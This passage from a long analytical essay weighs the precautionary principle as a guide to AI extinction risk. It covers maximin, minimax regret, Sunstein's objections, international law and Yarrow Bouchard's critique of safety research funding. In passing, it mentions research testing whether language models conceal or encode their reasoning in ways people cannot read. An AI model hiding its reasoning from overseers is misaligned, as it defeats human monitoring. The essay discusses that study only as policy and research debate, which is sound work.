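Alexander considers three ways of making Cowen's argument stronger. One is to argue that inventions very rarely kill everyone, so people should assume that AI won't either until they have strong evidence that it will. But the estimated risk depends on what they compare AI with. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. The risk looks close to 100 percent if they instead compare AI with the dozen or so times, by Alexander's count, that a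 more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred outcomes and so has a chance of about 1 percent. That reasoning would let anyone lower the estimated danger by thinking up more outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but listing these possibilities makes nobody safer. Finally, Cowen might mean that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

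This defeats any argument that infers safety directly from ignorance. But Cowen may have meant, more modestly, that since nobody can predict where a technology will lead, the best guide is a general policy, and going ahead has served people well. The starship example does not refute that, although a policy that worked for printing may not work for a technology that could leave nobody to correct the mistake.

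Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is also doubtful. Alexander says the right answer to whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" is 50 percent, because nobody has a reason to favor either answer. But that figure depends on how one divides the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander finds in counting outcomes. With two possibilities, "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", each gets 50 percent. If the second is split into "AI takes control but spares people" and "people stay in control", the probability of extinction drops to a third. Total uncertainty is therefore no more evidence that AI is dangerous than that it is safe. Alexander's estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction has to rest on specific reasons for expecting harm, as Alexander accepts.

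### Research or a ban

Since 2025, supporters of precaution have increasingly disagreed about the remedy. Some want development to continue under controls while researchers work on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulation can help this research, for instance by requiring companies to have experts attack their models to find faults. It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists first voluntarily stopped the riskier experiments, then met to assess the dangers and agreed on stricter containment for more dangerous work. Decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. However, AI companies have far more money at stake and closer rivals than those biologists had.

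Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be developed safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it has been shown to be safe. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in the United States and Britain. The same month, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* presents prohibition as the way to prevent extinction. These campaigners do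 not always use the term "precautionary principle", but they follow its pattern, since they want governments to act before anyone has proved the danger.

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty that could halt development for decades and would also stop research aimed at building superintelligence. It argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate such a treaty. It concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the limits might have to be fairly broad within AI. Work that helps people understand powerful AI can also help them build it, so supporters of the two remedies may disagree about particular projects.

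*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) uses the precautionary principle to ask whether anyone should build AGI. It argues that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, in which case solving alignment would not be enough. The paper gives what it calls the principle's "strongest formulation", but the wording is close to that of the Rio Declaration, the standard weak version. It also treats the principle as a guide to who bears the burden of proof, which the Declaration does not mention. The paper does not call for a ban, saying the principle is not "an absolute prohibition".

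Critics often object that a ban would fail unless everyone joined. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the October 2025 statement, the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It concluded that an American moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* replies that countries might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. But the treaty's drafters admitted that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

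### Maximin and its conditions

The most precise argument from uncertainty to precaution uses maximin, a rule that compares options only by their worst outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, with option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends B because a slap on the wrist is better than getting shot.

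That seems sensible only if the probabilities are unknown. If A almost always paid $100 and B almost always led to the slap, many people would take the small risk of getting shot, just as they accept the risk of driving to work. Maximin ignores probabilities, so its supporters have to say when ignoring them is reasonable.

John Rawls, the political philosopher, gave three conditions. Rawls used maximin to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. It is most plausible when:

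- the chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the chooser cares little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added a fourth, that the threat must be realistic. Without it, people following maximin would have to guard against any disaster they could imagine. How realistic the threat must be is a separate dispute. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. The crops now look like a poor example, which suggests that people can easily believe a new technology meets the conditions when it doesn't.

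In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin directly to AI. Some commentators had said that governments should ignore catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments already act on such risks, such as pandemics and climate change. He argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, it is better than waiting for exact figures.

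But Tokson also relies on figures. He cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. This conflicts with Bengio's figure of 5 percent for the median researcher, so the two must rely on different surveys or different questions. Tokson adds that people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, such as the development of superhuman AI and a failure to align it. The more a supporter trusts such estimates, the less reason there is to use maximin, because its first condition is that there are no reliable probabilities. Tokson can coherently answer that the estimates are good enough to show that the threat is realistic but too rough for calculating expected value, though this is a narrow position.

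### Two remedies under the same conditions

Two possible remedies are a modest programme of safety research and a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. Reliable probabilities are equally lacking in both cases, and the question of whether the threat is realistic is the same, but people may reasonably want better evidence before they accept the more expensive remedy.

They differ most over the condition requiring the chooser to care little about the gains given up. A research programme uses money and skilled people's time. All the charitable money for AI safety is tiny compared with what companies spend on development. Few people would notice losing that amount, but it would matter to a charity that could have spent it on malaria nets.

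A halt gives up much more, including the lives that earlier medicines would have saved. Bengio's phrase about curing cancer "a bit later" suits a delay of months, but not the decades the proposed treaty allows for. Rawls's condition requires that people care little about further gains, which may be true of someone healthy and comfortable, but someone poor or ill may care a great deal. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to drop this condition or argue that AI short of superintelligence could provide most of the benefits.

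The condition about unacceptable outcomes creates a problem for research instead. Extinction is certainly unacceptable, but maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, and a research programme might fail, in which case everyone dies and the money is gone as well. Strictly applied, maximin slightly favours doing nothing over funding research, because research makes extinction less likely without ruling it out. A halt could rule it out for as long as the halt lasted, but only if every country took part, because developers elsewhere would carry on if just one country stopped.

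Maximin thus fits a complete halt in one respect and inexpensive research in another. Supporters of research can avoid this difficulty by dropping strict maximin. They can argue that research lowers the chance of disaster, whatever that chance is, by enough to justify its small cost. This argument doesn't require exact probabilities, but it does require some reason to think the research works, and critics deny that there is one.

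### Sunstein's objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has some sympathy for using maximin when probabilities are unknown, and has considered four objections to it. Sunstein thinks the weakest is that the argument for the rule is trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Real precautions seldom require so little. Eliminating the worst that AI could do would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

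Supporters of a research programme can accept most of this, because their proposal is cheap and an obvious conclusion is still worth stating if people fail to act on it. The number of possible catastrophes is a harder problem for them. A society that paid to eliminate each of a thousand such threats would have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but far more likely. Low cost is therefore a good reason to fund a precaution only if the society can also explain why it is funding this one and not the others.

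The next objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible, while the other makes a very bad outcome likely but has a slightly less terrible worst case. Only someone with an unlimited fear of the worst would choose the second. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes that there are none. His reply is weaker if people know a range. Under maximin, someone who was sure that the chance of disaster lay between 0.02 and 0.05 percent would still have to avoid it, whatever they had to give up, which does look like an extreme fear of risk. People who put the danger from AI between, say, 1 and 10 percent are in a similar position, although their range is high enough to justify considerable precautions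 without maximin.

Some economists object that uncertainty always involves probabilities. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every possible event, since their choices reveal how likely they think it is. A supporter of maximin can reply, as Elster did, that these probabilities may not be worth acting on. Suppose an urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw blue and lose $1,000 if you draw green. Whether you agree to play may show something about your confidence, but it doesn't show how many of the balls are blue.

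The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that such pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually at least put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, and then they have better methods than maximin. A defender of maximin therefore has to show that AI is an exception. Sunstein is inclined to think it may be. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

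Sunstein settles on a rough comparison rather than a fixed rule. People who don't know the probabilities can often still judge how much worse one worst case is than another, and how much they would give up to avoid it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which is absurd because the possible loss is so small by comparison. But maximin makes sense when the worst case is a catastrophe and avoiding it requires giving up little.

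With AI, both the best and worst cases are extreme, so comparing them doesn't clearly show whether a long halt is justified. The comparison does clearly favour inexpensive measures that would reduce the danger. Sunstein goes somewhat further and considers strong protective measures reasonable when people face a real possibility of catastrophe, can't estimate its probability and would be unwise to wait for more information.

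### A duty under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They first argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They point out that treaties on climate, the seas, chemicals and biotechnology contain it or something like it, and that some of these protect human health as well as nature. From this, they infer that the principle also covers dangerous technologies. They conclude that, since many experts warn that AI could do irreversible harm, scientific disagreement does not justify delay.

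Proponents of preparing for AGI also argue that the precautionary principle requires action rather than merely permitting it. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring companies to work on the deep seabed must take precautions over that work wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that ignored such signs would fail in its duty to take proper care (due diligence).

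The final argument is based on the human right to life, mainly because courts and committees already hear human rights complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site near people's homes. On this argument, states would have to regulate AI companies, although human rights law does not bind those companies directly. A state's duty might also extend to people abroad who could be harmed by AI developed on its territory.

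The least secure claim is that the principle applies outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the contrary authorities in their footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that general international law restricts the principle to the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body said the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law.

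The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has since strengthened part of the argument with a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a UN information centre, says that the precautionary principle "applies in full" to the problem. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the court agreed that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. That supports the step from permission to duty. But that duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment, so a lawyer would still have to persuade a court to extend it to AI. The ICJ also said that states must cooperate in good faith on climate change but "are not required to conclude treaties". So even if the opinion did extend to AI, it would not oblige any state to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

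The human rights cases leave a similar gap. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, which concerned police protection of particular people, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to life that the authorities knew or should have known about. Druzin and colleagues prefer later decisions that accept more distant threats, including a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about sea-level rise expected in 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee considered that threat but did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. Scientists also understand fairly well how waste sites and rising seas cause harm. A court that accepted those cases could still decide that extinction by AI was not reasonably foreseeable.

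Druzin and colleagues would like to go further and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden.

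It is easier to show that international law allows precautionary regulation. In an asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted AI on safety grounds could use that reasoning if a trading partner complained, but precaution would not free it from its trade agreements.

Even if the stronger argument succeeds, it does little to determine what states must do. States have some freedom in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government could plausibly meet the duty by licensing and supervising developers and keeping the risks under review, without banning superintelligence or paying for any alignment research.

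## The case that precaution cannot support weakly grounded research

People can agree that AGI might be extremely dangerous and still have no idea how to make it safer. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who has followed effective altruism since before it had a name, thinks this is true today. If she is right, precaution gives people a reason to want protection from AGI but not to fund any particular research.

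The objection appears in two pieces, both by Bouchard, the sceptic who would spend "low millions" of dollars. In the first, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (Bouchard, 2025), she makes most of the argument in the comments, where she answers the professional forecaster David Mathers and other forum members. The second, *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, appeared in 2026 on her blog, Strange Cosmos, which she often links to from the forum.

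She also believes that AGI is very unlikely in the next decade and that safety research will achieve far more once people know how to build it. Someone could reject both beliefs and still accept that nobody yet knows enough to prepare.

### The steps of the argument

Bouchard's argument is spread over many comments. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. To take precautions against AGI, people need some idea of what would make it less dangerous.
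2. What would make it less dangerous depends on how it works.
3. Researchers have several incompatible theories of how AGI will work, and nobody knows which is right, or whether any of them is.
4. Research that helps if one theory is right may be useless or harmful if another is.
5. The precautionary principle doesn't tell anyone which theory is right, so it can't justify choosing one research programme over the others.

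The first step is hard to deny. The second is true of alignment research but less true of some other preparations. A country can protect its power stations from hackers without knowing how the hackers' software works, and governments could stop companies from building larger models without knowing what those models would be like. Bouchard's argument therefore applies mainly to technical research, though a government that wanted to ban AGI would still need some idea of what to ban.

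For the fourth step, Bouchard imagines that the first AGI turns out to be friendly and wise, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. Its developers then apply the alignment techniques they have prepared, which backfire and make it dangerous. She argues that nobody can say how likely this is, so nobody can assume that alignment research will at worst do nothing.

Finally, she explains why she thinks "just in case" is a misleading way to ask for money. According to *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, people who make this request usually believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years and that it will come from large language models, mostly through more computing power and data. They also expect AGI to have goals very unlike human ones and to be much easier to build than to make safe. These beliefs may be true, but precaution doesn't support any of them. A cautious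 donor who thinks AGI will require a discovery nobody has made yet has no obvious reason to fund research on language models.

Not everyone who wants more safety research holds all of these beliefs. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied to Bouchard's forum post that people need only think there is "a sufficient chance of imminent AGI" to justify precautions. But this more modest position still requires an assumption about which precautions would help.

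### String theory, atomic bombs and the Tao Te Ching

Bouchard illustrates the argument with three analogies, the most elaborate of which concerns physics. Suppose people feared that the universe might suddenly end and suspected that they might be able to prevent it. Whether the danger is real, when it would happen and how to stop it would all depend on which fundamental theory of physics is correct. There are about half a dozen versions of string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and these allow an enormous number of possible universes (10<sup>500</sup> is a common estimate). Many physicists think string theory is a mistake. Bouchard asks how anyone would spend $10 billion on reducing this risk, and sees no answer except to fund basic physics, which governments already do.

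The physics example shows that people can call something an existential risk without learning anything about how to reduce it. It doesn't quite show that the fear would leave the budget unchanged, because a worried donor would first fund the parts of physics most relevant to whether the universe is stable. The example also has no equivalent of today's AI models, which researchers can experiment on. Some of what they learn may apply to AGI, though how much is a separate dispute.

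In the second analogy, people in the 1890s somehow foresee bombs that can destroy a city and worry that their own country will set one off by accident. They don't know whether the bombs will use gravity, ice or "energy from other dimensions", so they can't design a safety mechanism. Bouchard estimates that by the late 1930s and the 1940s, people's ability to prevent accidental detonations was millions of times greater.

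The figure is a guess, but nobody in 1895 could have designed a safety lock for an atomic bomb. People could have tried to make rules, though. In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903. Diplomats can evidently regulate weapons that engineers don't yet understand, but the example is weak evidence that such rules work, since countries bombed one another's cities from the air in the First World War.

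A bigger difficulty is deciding which period in the history of nuclear science AI now resembles. If AGI will need science that nobody has discovered, the 1890s may be a fair comparison. If it will develop out of present models, the late 1930s are closer, when physicists had split uranium but nobody had built a bomb. By Bouchard's account, people could do something useful at that point. Her analogy can't settle which comparison is right, because she has to assume the answer to choose the date.

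The third analogy is a request for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, could make AGI less dangerous. The applicant says the study might save the world. Almost everyone would turn this down, including people who think AGI is likely to kill them, which means almost everyone wants some reason to think a project would help. Most safety researchers can give one. For example, people who test whether a model conceals its reasoning can explain how the results might lead to better monitoring. Their explanation may be wrong, but a donor can examine it, and the Tao applicant hasn't offered anything comparable.

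### Proof of harm and proof of the remedy

Bouchard's objection is strongest when it doesn't depend on the number of theories. The precautionary principle lets people act before they have proved that something is harmful, but not assume that their response will work. The Rio Declaration, for instance, calls for cost-effective measures, and Resnik's version of the principle calls for reasonable ones.

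This problem seldom arose in the cases the principle was invented for. If a regulator suspects that a factory's chemical is poisoning a river, she can ban its release, and the ban will help if she's right. Her only doubt is whether the harm is real. A donor to alignment research faces two doubts, because AGI may not be dangerous, and even if it is, the research may not make it safer.

People who argue from small probabilities often leave out the chance that the research would work. The forum reader who thought a 10 percent chance of AGI was "more than enough" to justify present spending gave only the chance of the threat. If a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing disaster if AGI arrives, its overall chance of preventing one is at most 1 in 10,000. That may still be worth paying for when everyone's life is at stake, but its supporters have to defend the 1 in 1,000 as well as the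 10 percent.

Chappell worried that critics like Bouchard were planning only for the most likely future and ignoring worse ones. He pointed out that this would be disastrous in aviation safety, nuclear safety and insurance. Bouchard denied doing this, and Chappell's examples don't answer her other objection. Engineers know a lot about why aircraft crash, and a fire insurer can compensate a family without understanding how the fire started, so in both cases people know roughly what they are getting for their money.

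It would be unreasonable to demand proof that research will succeed, since people do research to find out what works. Another forum member, David T, suggested a lower standard, under which supporters of a proposal need some confidence that the threat is possible and that the proposal "at least doesn't increase the threat". He notes that some people concerned about AI once donated to a charity that became a commercial AI developer, while others now donate to lobbyists who want to pause AI. He argues that the two groups can hardly both have been right, and that both may have been wrong.

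David T's standard is a sensible minimum, but the Tao Te Ching project would probably meet it, because it is hard to see how studying an old book could make AGI more dangerous. To justify spending billions, supporters also need some reason to think the research will do good.

### The dying lake

Decision theorists disagree about whether a doubtful remedy counts as a precaution. Hansson's example of the dying lake shows why. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, the death of the lake has a value of −12, and the harm that iron acetate would do to land animals has a value of −5. Each column of the encyclopedia's table assumes that one of the three scientific opinions about the lake is right.

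| | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first value as 5. This must be a misprint for −5, because the regrets it goes on to calculate are correct only for −5.)

The worst outcome with iron acetate has a value of −17, because the lake may die and the animals suffer as well. The worst outcome without it has a value of −12. Doing nothing is therefore the best choice under maximin, and Hansson considers it the precautionary choice.

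People who follow minimax regret choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off they end up than if they had chosen correctly. If the iron acetate would have saved the lake, people who do nothing end up with −12 instead of −5, so their regret is 7. If the lake would have recovered anyway, people who treat it end up with −5 instead of 0, so their regret is 5. Treating the lake also leads to a regret of 5 if it would have died either way. The largest possible regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so people following minimax regret would treat it.

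Chisholm and Clarke, who prefer this second rule, point out that it can recommend a precaution even when nobody knows whether the precaution will work. The damage it might prevent just has to be large enough. To see how large, suppose the treatment harms the animals by some other amount and everything else stays the same:

| Harm done by the treatment | Worst outcome if people treat the lake | Worst outcome if they do nothing | Largest regret if they treat it | Largest regret if they do nothing | Choice under minimax regret |
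|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 | −12 | 1 | 11 | Treat |
| 5 | −17 | −12 | 5 | 7 | Treat |
| 6 | −18 | −12 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 7 | −19 | −12 | 7 | 5 | Do nothing |

Minimax regret recommends the treatment as long as it does less than half as much damage as the death of the lake. Maximin rejects it even when the damage is tiny, because the lake might still die and the treatment would have been wasted. Maximin would accept the treatment only if it did no harm or had another benefit that made up for the harm. Chisholm and Clarke like policies with such an added benefit, which they call "dual purpose", such as a climate policy that also improves the local environment.

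Minimax regret seems to support funding safety research, but it isn't a good answer to Bouchard because it also supports the Tao Te Ching project. Safety research is like a very mild treatment, since even a few billion dollars is a small loss compared with human extinction. But the rule ignores how likely each opinion is, so if someone adds the opinion that the *Tao Te Ching* contains the one idea that will save humanity, the largest regret will come from refusing that project a grant.

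The same feature can also make the rule reject good research. Suppose a fourth group of scientists thinks that the lake will recover if people leave it alone but that iron acetate will kill it. Their scenario corresponds to Bouchard's friendly AGI. If the treatment does 1 unit of harm to the animals, people who treat the lake might end up with −13 when they could have had 0. The largest regret from treating the lake is then 13, compared with 11 for doing nothing, so minimax regret switches to doing nothing, and it would do so however little harm the treatment did.

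Following the rule is therefore sensible only if someone has already decided which opinions to take seriously. If every imaginable opinion counts, nearly any remedy might be the only one that works or might be a disaster. Hansson's lake example avoids this problem because the three opinions come from scientists who have presumably studied the lake.

Treating the lake has the higher expected value if the chance that it saves the lake, minus the chance that it kills it, is greater than the harm to the animals divided by 12. For Hansson's original treatment, the difference has to be more than about 42 percentage points. For a treatment that does only 0.12 units of harm, it has to be more than 1 percentage point. So people need much less evidence for a remedy that does little harm than for one that does a lot, but they still need some reason to think that it is more likely to help than to make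 things worse.

### Counting theories

Bouchard doesn't think anyone can assign such probabilities to AGI research, because there are too many ways AGI might work. She counts at least five proposed routes to AGI and at least six theories of how the mind works, but says the relevant number of possibilities might be a hundred, a million or infinite. She suggests paying a large group of philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to spend a year listing every distinct theory they find somewhat plausible. Nobody knows whether they would list a handful of theories or thousands.

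In another thought experiment, she supposes that 100 bits of information are enough to state the correct theory, and says this would leave 10,000 possibilities. But each bit has two possible values, so 100 bits allow 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, whereas 10,000 is only 100 squared. The mistake makes her point look weaker than she intended, but correcting it doesn't help her much. Nearly all of those combinations would be nonsense, like nearly all strings of a hundred letters, so nobody would need to prepare for them.

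A research programme's chance of being relevant depends on how likely its theory is to be true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will develop out of present models, and that a programme can help only in that case. The programme then has a 10 percent chance of being relevant, whether the other 90 percent is divided between four theories or a million. The number of theories would matter if they were all equally likely, but there is no reason to think they are. Tyler Cowen's argument about AI has the same weakness if it treats extinction as just one of a hundred possible outcomes.

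Some research may also be useful under many theories. AGI might be a language model or something nobody has thought of, but either way it would help to know how to prevent its theft and how to investigate an accident. Counting theories makes each look like a separate gamble, though they may have much in common.

Bouchard's better point is that people can't work out how likely the theories are without first doing much of the science. She therefore thinks that "mitigating existential risk" and "doing basic science" are the same thing unless people make very specific assumptions about AGI. This is a reason to distrust precise figures, but not a reason to give all theories equal weight until the science is finished. People can adjust the weights as they learn more.

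Mathers asked Bouchard how much she would change her mind about AI's creativity if models scored 80 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by about June 2027. She replied that she wasn't sure the test meant more than any other, and that an AI that behaved like a playful toddler or a cat would impress her much more. She thought that even if AI became good at mathematical research, this might be a breakthrough in only one field, as AlphaFold was for predicting protein structures.

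AI now does original research in mathematics. Someone who was undecided between the theories should now give more weight to the ones that imply present methods can achieve a lot. This research doesn't prove that AGI will come from present methods, and Bouchard had already explained how she would interpret it.

### What Mathers said in reply

Mathers mainly complained that Bouchard kept switching between two positions. Sometimes she said nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the best preparation is ordinary science. At other times she seemed to say that AGI is known to be far off, so preparing for it now is pointless.

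In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. In February 2026 she put it at much less than 1 in 10,000 for the next decade. Earlier in their exchange, Mathers had pointed out that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, nobody should be extremely confident that AGI won't arrive within five years. Bouchard answered that most discussion of AGI forecasts is "mostly pointless" and that "You can't squeeze Bayesian blood from a stone of uncertainty" (Bayesians use probabilities to express how confident they are). She said that her own figures were only subjective guesses and that she gave them because other people on the forum wouldn't discuss the subject without a number.

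That answer isn't very satisfying, because 1 in 10,000 is a strange way to express uncertainty. But her two positions can be reconciled. In 1800, someone could have been certain that no balloon would reach the Moon without having any idea what would. Similarly, Bouchard thinks that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, that current systems can't do this, and that making them bigger won't help. She can be confident about that without knowing what will work.

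Bouchard's argument about precaution then depends on her confidence about what will lead to AGI. If people really have no idea how AGI will work, they can't rule out that it will resemble present models, so research on those models has a reasonable chance of being relevant. Ignorance alone would only make her unsure whether the research is useful. To show that the research's chance of being relevant is negligible, she has to argue that present methods almost certainly won't lead to AGI. This is a substantial scientific claim that many AI researchers reject, and she has to defend it like any other.

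Mathers also asked why basic science would help people prepare for AGI if present models are too different from it to teach anyone anything. Bouchard replied that thirty years ago many researchers worked on symbolic AI, which follows hand-written rules, and she doubts that spending a hundred or a thousand times more on it would have taught anyone much about AGI. That is plausible, but someone doing basic research in the 1990s wouldn't have known that symbolic AI was the wrong thing to study. Bouchard's own proposal requires telling promising science from unpromising science, and she has no better way to do this than the people she criticises.

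Basic science also affects risk. Bouchard wants to know which research would advance AI's fundamental capabilities, partly because she thinks people need this knowledge before they can make AGI safe. Someone who fears AGI might reply that the same knowledge would help companies build it sooner.

Finally, Mathers doubted that the objection applied to much of what donors were funding. He looked at seven recent grants from Coefficient Giving, including ones for new tests for dangerous abilities, a study of whether language models encode their reasoning in ways people can't read, a workshop on governance, and secure facilities for evaluating models. Several had nothing to do with alignment techniques. Bouchard admitted that she didn't know the details, but her general impression was that very little of the funding made sense as preparation for AGI. Another participant, Mjreard, said Bouchard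 hadn't made a serious effort to understand the work.

Mathers and Mjreard make the stronger case on this point. Bouchard may be right that a given project would teach people nothing about AGI, but to show this she would have to examine the project and explain what it wrongly assumes, not rely on a general argument. Mathers's list shows that donors fund several kinds of work but, as he acknowledged, not that the work is any good.

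### What Bouchard would fund instead

*Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* also explains how Bouchard would spend her few million dollars. Researchers would ask what sort of technology could lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when it will arrive, and whether its goals would resemble human goals. They would not have to believe or disbelieve that AGI is a threat. Bouchard would prefer academics with relevant qualifications who publish in good peer-reviewed journals. Funding would increase if they found evidence of danger and stay low otherwise.

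She compares this with how scientists deal with other possible catastrophes. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027 to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Volcanologists have set up the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, mainly to improve monitoring, and health officials watch for outbreaks of dangerous viruses. In all three cases, people are spending money to find out about the threat.

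These are good examples of careful investigation, but they don't support such a small budget, since NEO Surveyor alone will cost more than $1 billion. Scientists also sometimes test a remedy before they find a specific threat. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to see whether it could change the asteroid's path. Bouchard could fairly answer that astronomers already understood how asteroids move, so they had good reason to expect the test to be informative.

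Bouchard's plan also has a smaller version of the problem she finds in other people's plans. Someone has to choose which academics to fund, and an expert on language models will investigate AGI differently from an expert on the brain. She accepts that it may be impossible to predict AGI or say what it will be like before anyone knows how to build it, but she thinks researchers could study these difficulties too. That is reasonable, because a few million dollars is not much to lose if the research leads nowhere.

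The plan overlaps with what donors already fund. People who test models for dangerous abilities are partly trying to find out how real the danger is, and by Mathers's count, 7 of Coefficient Giving's 20 most recent grants had university researchers among their recipients. Bouchard would presumably approve of only some of these projects. She and Mathers both think someone should investigate the risk, but they disagree about how much to spend and which assumptions the research can safely make.

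## The case that the principle fails as a decision rule

Bouchard thinks precaution doesn't help people choose which research to fund. Other critics argue that it can't guide any choice, whether the hazard is AGI, a pesticide or a dam. They say strong precaution forbids the precautions it demands, conflicts with basic rules of rational choice, and gives opposite verdicts depending on how many decisions people consider together. These objections to using the principle as a decision rule don't affect its weak form, which only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

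### Precautions that might cause a catastrophe

Neil Manson divided the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, and used these parts to build an extreme version called the catastrophe principle. This version requires people to take precautions against any activity that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, even if they have no evidence that it will. Turner and Hartzell compare Manson's objection to it with a well-known objection to Pascal's wager.

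Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer forever in the afterlife. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe only to be safe and reward those who follow the evidence. Precautions have the same problem, because any of them could conceivably cause a catastrophe. A ban on AGI might start a nuclear war between a country that breaks it and the countries that enforce it. Even a small workshop on AI safety might give someone the idea for a disastrous invention. Anyone who follows the catastrophe principle must therefore avoid building AGI, banning it and holding workshops about it.

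Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, makes a similar objection that doesn't depend on catastrophes. Suppose the principle forbids any step that creates a risk of harm until someone has shown that it is safe. A regulator who approves a new drug exposes patients to side effects, while one who delays it leaves other patients to die of the disease. Approving the drug, delaying it and approving it for only some patients all create risks, so the principle forbids every option. As Sunstein puts it, the principle "leads in no direction at all". People find it helpful only if they focus on some risks and overlook others.

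Supporters can reply that only credible threats should count. Gardiner's version covers only realistic outcomes, and Resnik's covers only plausible threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik's tests of plausibility include whether a hypothesis fits with what scientists already believe, how much it explains, and whether there are precedents. A simpler test is a low-probability threshold. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes such thresholds as widespread in American risk regulation, where officials' decisions depend partly on whether the chance of an outcome is above or below the threshold.

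With a limit of this kind, people can hold the workshop unless someone explains how it would cause a catastrophe and offers some evidence. Manson's objection then fails, because it applies only to a version of the principle with the weakest possible knowledge condition. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence people need before the principle applies, the fewer uncertain cases it covers, and uncertain cases were the reason for having it. This difficulty is less serious because regulators often have evidence that falls between bare possibility and proof, like the pigs with liver cancer in Hansson's example.

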